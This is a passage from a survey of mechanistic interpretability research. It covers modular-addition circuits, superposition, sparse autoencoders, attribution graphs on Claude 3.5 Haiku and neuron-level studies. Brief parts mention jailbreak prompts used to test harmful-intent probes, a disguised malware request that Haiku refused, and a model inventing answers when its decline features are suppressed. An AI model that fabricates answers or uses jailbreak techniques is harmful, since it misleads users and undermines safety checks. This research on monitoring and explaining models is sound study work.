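Here $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It sets how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind around the circle. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It then combines the two points with the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

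$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

This step also handles the remainder. If the sum goes past $p$, the angle goes around the circle $k$ extra times and ends up in the same place.

Finally, the network compares the combined angle with the angle $\theta_c$ of every possible answer $c$, using a third identity:

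$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

The output weights contain the values of $\cos\theta_c$ and $\sin\theta_c$, so the network only has to multiply and add. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the results. Leaving aside how much weight each frequency gets, the score for answer $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

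Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which is true only of the correct answer.

We can work through a small case by hand, with $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The sum is 8, so the answer should be 1. For $k = 1$, each step is a seventh of a circle, or about 51.4°, which puts 3 at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and the sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The identities give a combined cosine of 0.623 and a combined sine of 0.782. Those are the coordinates of the point at 51.4°, which is the position of 1. The table shows the scores of all seven answers for each frequency.

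| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| $k=3$ | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but the answers 0 and 2 score fairly close to the correct answer, 1. Adding the other frequencies puts 1 far ahead, because each wrong answer scores high on some circles and low on others. The extra frequencies matter more for larger $p$. With $p = 113$ and one frequency, the best wrong answers would score 0.998 and the correct one would score 1, so a tiny error could change the result.

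### Testing the rule

Nanda and colleagues found that their main network relied on five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula in sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

A good fit could be a coincidence, so the researchers also replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas. The network's accuracy did not change, and its loss, a measure of error that also counts low confidence in the right answer, rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

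That last result supports the rule, but it also shows that the network does not match it exactly. If it did, replacing the network's computation with the formula would leave the loss unchanged. The network carries out the rule plus some leftover activity that slightly hurts its performance. This is a milder version of what Smolensky expected, since the network departs only slightly from the rule.

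The result also fits Davies's account of tacit knowledge. The rule for modular addition isn't written out anywhere in the network, but the same few frequencies contribute to its answers for thousands of pairs of numbers, a common cause that a lookup table would lack.

### How the rule formed

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies mattered, they looked for them earlier in training. At each stage they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them.

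For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its performance on both the training pairs and new pairs hardly changed. But removing the frequencies did more and more damage, so the network must have been moving from memorised answers to the rule. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the rest of the memorised solution, and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

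A researcher who watched only the network's answers would have missed the middle stage. A tree fitted to its answers on the training pairs would have looked the same at the beginning and end of that stage, although the network was changing how it produced the answers.

These networks generalised only when training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, or some similar pressure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the network as containing two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay favours the circuit that can produce high scores with smaller weights, which here is the one that generalises.

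Researchers have since partly explained how individual neurons come to fit the rule. A neuron tuned to one frequency has a phase for each of the two inputs, which is the point in the cycle where it responds most strongly, and another phase for the answers it supports. For the addition to be correct, the output phase must equal the sum of the two input phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives equations in which any mismatch between the output phase and this sum makes the input and output phases rotate until they match. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same alignment in networks trained on a more general form of the task.

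### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks with perfect accuracy turned out to add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied addition modulo 59. They called the procedure that Nanda's team had found the Clock, because adding 3 hours to 10 o'clock works the same way. In the procedure they called the Pizza, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

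$$\cos\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer from the line, much as one might identify a slice of pizza. How far the midpoint lies from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. The score for one frequency therefore has an extra factor:

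$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. A Clock gives that answer a score of 1 for all three sums, but a Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the network can easily mistake which line it is on. Using several circles largely solves the problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, and 91.4% with three circles.

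The researchers distinguished the procedures partly by how well each formula fitted the scores. In a network whose attention they had fixed to treat every position alike, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation on a single circle. The Clock formula still accounted for about 75%, which could seem a good fit without a better formula for comparison. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock. As the researchers gradually increased the role of attention across many networks, they saw a sharp shift from Pizzas to Clocks, and some networks may have combined both.

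In the same experiments, only 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these for later. So the two well-understood procedures do not cover every network that learns even this very simple task.

### One family or two?

Later researchers argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares that procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 15 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and several leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, but only 8 does both.

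In the networks, each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. In the table for $p = 7$, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 for the first frequency, 1, 4 and 5 for the second, and 1, 3 and 6 for the third. Only 1 has a positive score for all three. This description holds whether the network adds angles or averages points. It also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of $p$, and the results of experiments over a wide range of sizes were consistent with this.

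Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They downloaded two of the networks from Zhong's study, one labelled a Clock and the other a Pizza, and examined the inputs to the neurons for a given frequency. In a pure Clock, these inputs should form a circle. In both networks they formed the filled disc of a Pizza instead, as they did in most of the hundreds of similar networks the team trained.

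That is good evidence against two completely separate mechanisms, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores remain. Those scores depended strongly on $a-b$ in one network and only weakly in the other. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still used the distinction in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, where they checked their networks for both computations and found only the one that Nanda's team had described.

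Sager and colleagues also showed that knowing the correct rule for a network isn't always enough to predict how it will respond to damage or further training. They trained networks to add modulo 31 and changed how the training procedure divided the learning signal among neurons. With the usual method, the networks used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer. When every neuron received an equally strong signal, the number rose to about 254, though the networks still used the same rule. Networks that spread the computation across more neurons performed better after the researchers deleted some, but networks that concentrated it were about twice as quick to learn subtraction afterwards.

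Clocks and Pizzas belong to one family because both narrow down the answer on several circles. Knowing that a network belongs to this family isn't enough to determine whether it adds two angles, as a Clock does, or averages two points, as a Pizza does.

### Proofs as a score for explanations

Ablations and formulas show that an explanation fits, but researchers still have to decide whether it fits well enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the stricter standard of using the explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Shorter proofs and guaranteed accuracies closer to the real accuracy indicate better explanations.

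Researchers studied 151 small transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. This proof is like a record of every multiplication, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi judged a poor explanation. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which use more knowledge of the network than this. The table gives average results for four of the 102, measuring proof length by the number of arithmetic operations.

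| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Use its division into separate paths | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| Same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The second proof saves so much work because it needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. If a network picks 50 in all the simpler versions of 10, 20, 50, 30, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, the mathematics of attention guarantees that it will also pick 50 in 10, 20, 50, 30.

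The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they have to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. An ablation might replace an unexplained component with its average, but a proof has to allow for the most harmful value the component could take. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that proofs lose less accuracy when the explanation is more faithful. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern the proof assumed.

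A weak guarantee doesn't always mean a bad explanation. The simple pattern of attention was about 620 times as strong as the next largest component, so ignoring the rest should have done almost no harm. Yet the guarantee became worthless when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the underlying matrices separately and assumed that all the small errors would combine in the worst way. The actual errors were far smaller. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could follow a simple rule and still have no short proof that it works.

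Some of the same researchers and new colleagues have since extended the method to modular addition and related operations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) notes that, for these operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee at the same length. The main obstacle to wider use was that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. The paper addresses this by showing how one could build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared list of features.

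For a small model that writes children's stories, the method has so far given a meaningful guarantee for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses automatic verification software to find circuits with provable guarantees, but such software is still too limited for state-of-the-art models.

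### From small networks to large ones

These studies show that training can produce a network that follows a rule nobody programmed into it, and that researchers can recover the rule in enough detail to predict the effects of interventions. This is evidence against any general claim that networks have only unstructured skill, but it is much weaker evidence that large networks follow rules in most of what they do.

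Researchers chose tasks such as modular addition because they have exact answers and short solutions. A network that adds modulo 113 can reach perfect accuracy by finding a compact rule. There may be no such rule for judging whether a paragraph is well written, and it would be hard to say what a proof of accuracy should establish.

The mathematics of the tasks also helped researchers choose how to analyse the networks, though it can be easy to choose wrongly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks trained on modular multiplication had learned to turn it into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up $3^5$, which is 5. The networks seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies when researchers analysed them with frequencies suited to adding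 the numbers themselves, but frequencies suited to the exponents revealed a simple pattern. For most things a language model does, nobody knows which mathematical description would reveal such a pattern, or whether one exists.

Careful researchers have disagreed about how a network works even when they understood the mathematics of its task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to networks that combine other kinds of operations, including rearrangements of a list. A later team studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded that they used a different mechanism.

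Larger networks are also harder to analyze. Nanda and colleagues could test their network on every possible input, but nobody can list every text a language model might be given. They also note that their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network with a single circuit for a single task. Larger models have many circuits and more layers in which small errors can build up.

Results from small networks sometimes carry over to different designs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image-generating model that had to add numbers shown as pictures, though the task was still modular addition. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a good theory of realistic networks to break down in many small or specially constructed cases.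 If they are right, small networks may be unusual in the respects that make them easy to explain. Researchers have to check this on large models directly, and they already disagree about whether language models do ordinary addition by rules of this kind.

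## Features and circuits found in large networks

Researchers who study a large language model have no known mathematical description to work from, so they usually first identify the properties the model represents and then study how it combines them into an answer.

### The feature hypothesis

At each position in a text, a language model's running total is a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. According to the feature hypothesis, each property that the model represents, such as being about Texas or being in French, has its own direction in that space. The further the point lies along the Texas direction, the more strongly the model represents Texas. If $d_1$, $d_2$ and so on are the directions and $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on are the strengths, the model's state is roughly a weighted sum:

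$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \cdots$$

For any one text, nearly all the features should have a strength of zero, because a text involves only a few of the things a model can represent. Circuits compute new features from earlier ones. For instance, a feature for Texas and a feature for questions that ask for a capital could both strengthen a feature that makes the model answer "Austin".

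Some properties need more than one direction, such as the positions on a circle that networks used to do modular addition. A discussion in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles from the AI company Anthropic, treats this as a small complication. It gives more weight to whether features behave linearly, meaning that the state for two features together is the sum of the states for each alone. If they don't, according to the discussion, "it's back to the drawing board".

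Researchers can directly measure the activations of a feature's vehicle, or carrier, but they have to infer its content, usually by reading texts on which the carrier is strongly active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that they mistakenly thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. It was active only when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first implies that the feature would also be active for 27 + 18, whose sum also ends in 5.

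A carrier can also look different depending on whether one studies what activates it or what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John, so someone relying on that description would miss what the neuron contributes to the answer.

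### Three features in two dimensions

If every feature needed a dimension to itself, a model could represent no more properties than it has dimensions. Superposition is the idea that a network gets around this limit by giving features directions that overlap. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three properties. The network can space the three directions evenly around a circle, 120° apart:

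$$d_{\text{Texas}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{French}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_{\text{cooking}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later layer reads a feature's strength by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the products. The table shows the readings for several texts.

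| The text is | Activations | Texas | French | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about Texas | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| in French | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| a recipe in French | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a Texan recipe in French | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the others are negative, so a layer that turns negative numbers into zero gives exactly the right result. For the French recipe, both features register at half strength. For the Texan recipe in French, the three directions cancel out, so the network represents the text the same way as one with none of the three properties. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. Large models have much more room, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles and so hardly interfere.

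The example also shows why superposition would make single neurons hard to interpret. The left-hand neuron activates at 1 for Texas and −0.5 for French and cooking, so anyone who studied it alone would see it respond to three unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small network that Anthropic's researchers trained to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons, which forced it to do something similar. Such experiments show that networks can use superposition when they have too few neurons. They don't show how much large language models use it. But after finding that many neurons in language models responded to apparently unrelated inputs, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

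### Recovering the directions

If a model stores features in overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder computes a strength for every item in its learned list and then tries to rebuild the model's activations from the items:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one item, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In a common version, training makes the following loss as small as possible, while keeping every direction the same length:

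$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared difference penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many features at once. The factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Training needs the penalty because overlapping directions allow many exact reconstructions of the same point. In the example, the point (1, 0) can be written as one unit of Texas, or as two units of Texas plus one each of French and cooking. The first has a penalty of $\lambda$ and the second $4\lambda$, so training favours the first. The penalty also introduces an error. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives Texas a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

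The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few items and doesn't refer to meaning. Researchers hope that those items will be the properties the model itself uses, but this can fail in several ways. One is feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks up into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completed with the word "during". Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they looked for a feature for saying "during", which should have been active on all twelve prompts. They found none, and longer lists tended to contain even narrower features. In such a case the content is easy to name, but no single feature on the list represents it.

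A related problem is absorption. A feature for American cities may stop responding to New York and Los Angeles because each has a feature of its own. Someone who sees that the general feature is inactive for New York might wrongly infer that the model doesn't treat New York as an American city.

Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda agreed with the general point but noted that it is hard to convert a loss in prediction accuracy into an accurate figure for computing power. Good scores for the interpretability of features also need to be read with care, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish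 Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders often score about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones.

### Google DeepMind's test

An imperfect list of features could still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 requests, some of which included jailbreaks (texts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training). They then tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks and on requests that only looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

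An ordinary probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues had hoped for the opposite result, because a classifier that can use only a few real concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. They did find the features useful for spotting such patterns, including that prompts from one source tended to end in brackets. But because other groups had also reported disappointing results, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

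The researcher Sam Marks disagreed with their interpretation. He thought that even a perfect list of features might not make classifiers of this kind generalise much better. Another participant suggested that the model may have its own concept, close to harmful intent but not identical to it. If so, even an autoencoder feature that captured the model's concept correctly would not fully match labels based on the human concept.

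Neither objection explains another result. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original activations, without limiting how many features the probe could use. This probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

### From Dallas to Austin

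Despite these faults, the method can help researchers trace how a model reaches a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences without representing Texas at all.

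To find out, they built an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on one another. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method. It begins with a cross-layer transcoder, which works much like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks from their inputs. Each feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block in that layer and in every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

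$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Its training, like an autoencoder's, penalised both inaccurate predictions and the use of many features.

The researchers then adapted this substitute to the prompt about Dallas. They fixed the attention blocks' choices of where to look at the values from the real model. They also added the transcoder's remaining errors to the graph as extra nodes without labels, so that the substitute gave exactly the same output as Haiku on this prompt. With attention fixed, the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

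$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct paths between the two features. If a Texas feature had a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions from all the arrows that point to it.

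Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts of the graph that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers by 20% the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. People then label each remaining feature by reading the texts that activate it, and group similar features together.

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" strengthened features for saying the name of a capital. The Texas and say-a-capital features together strengthened a group of features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that didn't go through Texas, so both initial guesses were partly right.

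### Testing the graph

The graph describes the substitute, and Haiku might work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

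The most informative test resembled an interchange intervention. The researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and found the features that represented California. Then, in the prompt about Dallas, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku then output "Sacramento", as the two-step account predicts and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not. The test also suggests that the same mechanism maps at least two states to their capitals, which is the kind of common cause that Davies required for tacit knowledge.

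These tests were less strict than they could have been. The researchers chose how strongly to push the features, and sometimes had to push harder on those for places other than American states. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the researchers also typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the greatest effect. The intervention method guaranteed some of the changes in intermediate features, so the changes in Haiku's final answer are better evidence.

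In a broader check on a smaller 18-layer model, the researchers made the same change in the substitute and in the original and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. A graph may therefore be wrong about many of the finer steps even when it is right about the broad ones.

### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even in those cases, they described only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. About 235 features were active at each position in a text, while the diagram of the Dallas prompt shows only a handful of feature groups.

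Attention is a more serious gap. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the model attends to some tokens rather than others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but it didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, which is the part that most needs explaining.

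The graph also shows only active features, though an inactive one can matter more. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names and facts suppress them. If Haiku makes up an answer about someone it has little information about, part of the explanation may be that something suppressed the features that would normally have made it decline.

### Back to neurons?

Learned features are costly to train and always leave some error, so several groups have reconsidered the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from the technology company Meta. The model had to choose verbs that agreed with their subjects, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the most influential ones and set all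 the others to their average activations. They scored a circuit by how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

$$\text{score} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the preference in three cases: the circuit alone, the model with all neurons set to their averages, and the full model. If these values were 4.6, 1 and 5, the score would be (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9.

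About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and averaging just those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which mix many neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about a hundred times as large as circuits built from the neurons' own activations.

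A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas study with neurons. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the ones in Haiku, and changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made it name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

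This is fairly good evidence for the two-step account, because a different method found the same steps in a different company's model. It is weaker evidence that networks have one correct division into parts, because the researchers already knew which groups to expect and chose the 23 neurons by hand. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

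Cammarata makes a much broader claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Working at the interpretability company Goodfire, he examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since they can do different jobs. By his preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He did not yet understand another 2–4%.

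The estimate depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A strict judge might count several jobs, and someone who ignored the weak activations would count one.

Cammarata thinks most mixed neurons result from ordinary generalisation. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had packed unrelated things together to save space. The best-known mixed neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now believes it detected a V shape common to both, according to an article by Newsroom America (2026) that summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

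In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes much overall.

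Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are compatible, because someone could roughly describe nearly every neuron and still know almost nothing about how millions of them together produce an answer. Cammarata regards the importance of combinations of neurons as an open question. They disagree mainly about how much progress it is to be able to describe individual neurons.

### Newer evidence on neurons

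More systematic studies followed in November. Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the running total. They used the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

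That supports Cammarata, but it is a different finding, because a neuron could contribute to several unrelated subjects at different times without ever contributing to two at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread widely through a network and still be readable.

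*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a 2026 Goodfire study by Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues, tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict what they do. In another Qwen model, most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a neuron's description, an AI judge could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired.

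*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the running total, where the need to save space is much greater, but not among the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. If so, the neurons could be readable, while reading the total they add to would still require a tool such as an autoencoder.

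Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues had found the same weakness in autoencoder features. Neurons steered models about as well as directions that researchers had to train, though.

### What a list of features omits

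Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to understand models fully by breaking them into components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has focused more on catching misbehaviour and finding its causes. This work requires information that even an accurate list of features doesn't contain.

A list of features doesn't show how much each one contributes to a decision. When a model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, the larger numeral and the larger unit point to different answers, so knowing that the model represents both doesn't explain its choice. An attribution graph includes weights, but only for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. They could make sense of many of these connections for addition but found most of the others hard to understand.

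The list also doesn't explain why training produced those features. The neuron for "do it yourself" makes sense only to someone who knows that it first responded to the letters "iy". Similarly, a direction for a character trait can show how a model represents the trait without showing which part of training produced it.

It is also uncertain how well an explanation will hold for new inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, and trying this on unusual texts such as nonsense and jailbreaks. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier given Haiku a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. They couldn't trace what had led to the refusal, because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were unlabelled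 errors.

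## Rule or heuristics: rival explanations of the same arithmetic

Two research teams looked inside some of the same language models as they did arithmetic, and reached different explanations. One team found a large collection of heuristics, partial cues that each favour certain answers and are right on many inputs but not all. The other found a version of the trigonometric rule that small networks use for modular addition. Either one team is wrong or both have described parts of the same process.

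### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models problems such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. To find the circuit, they took one feed-forward block or attention head (a unit within an attention block) at a time and replaced its output with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

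A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model produced the answer. The circuit consisted of these heads and every feed-forward block in the model. When the researchers set everything outside it to its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. Within each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5%, were enough. Many of these neurons responded to patterns a person can recognise.

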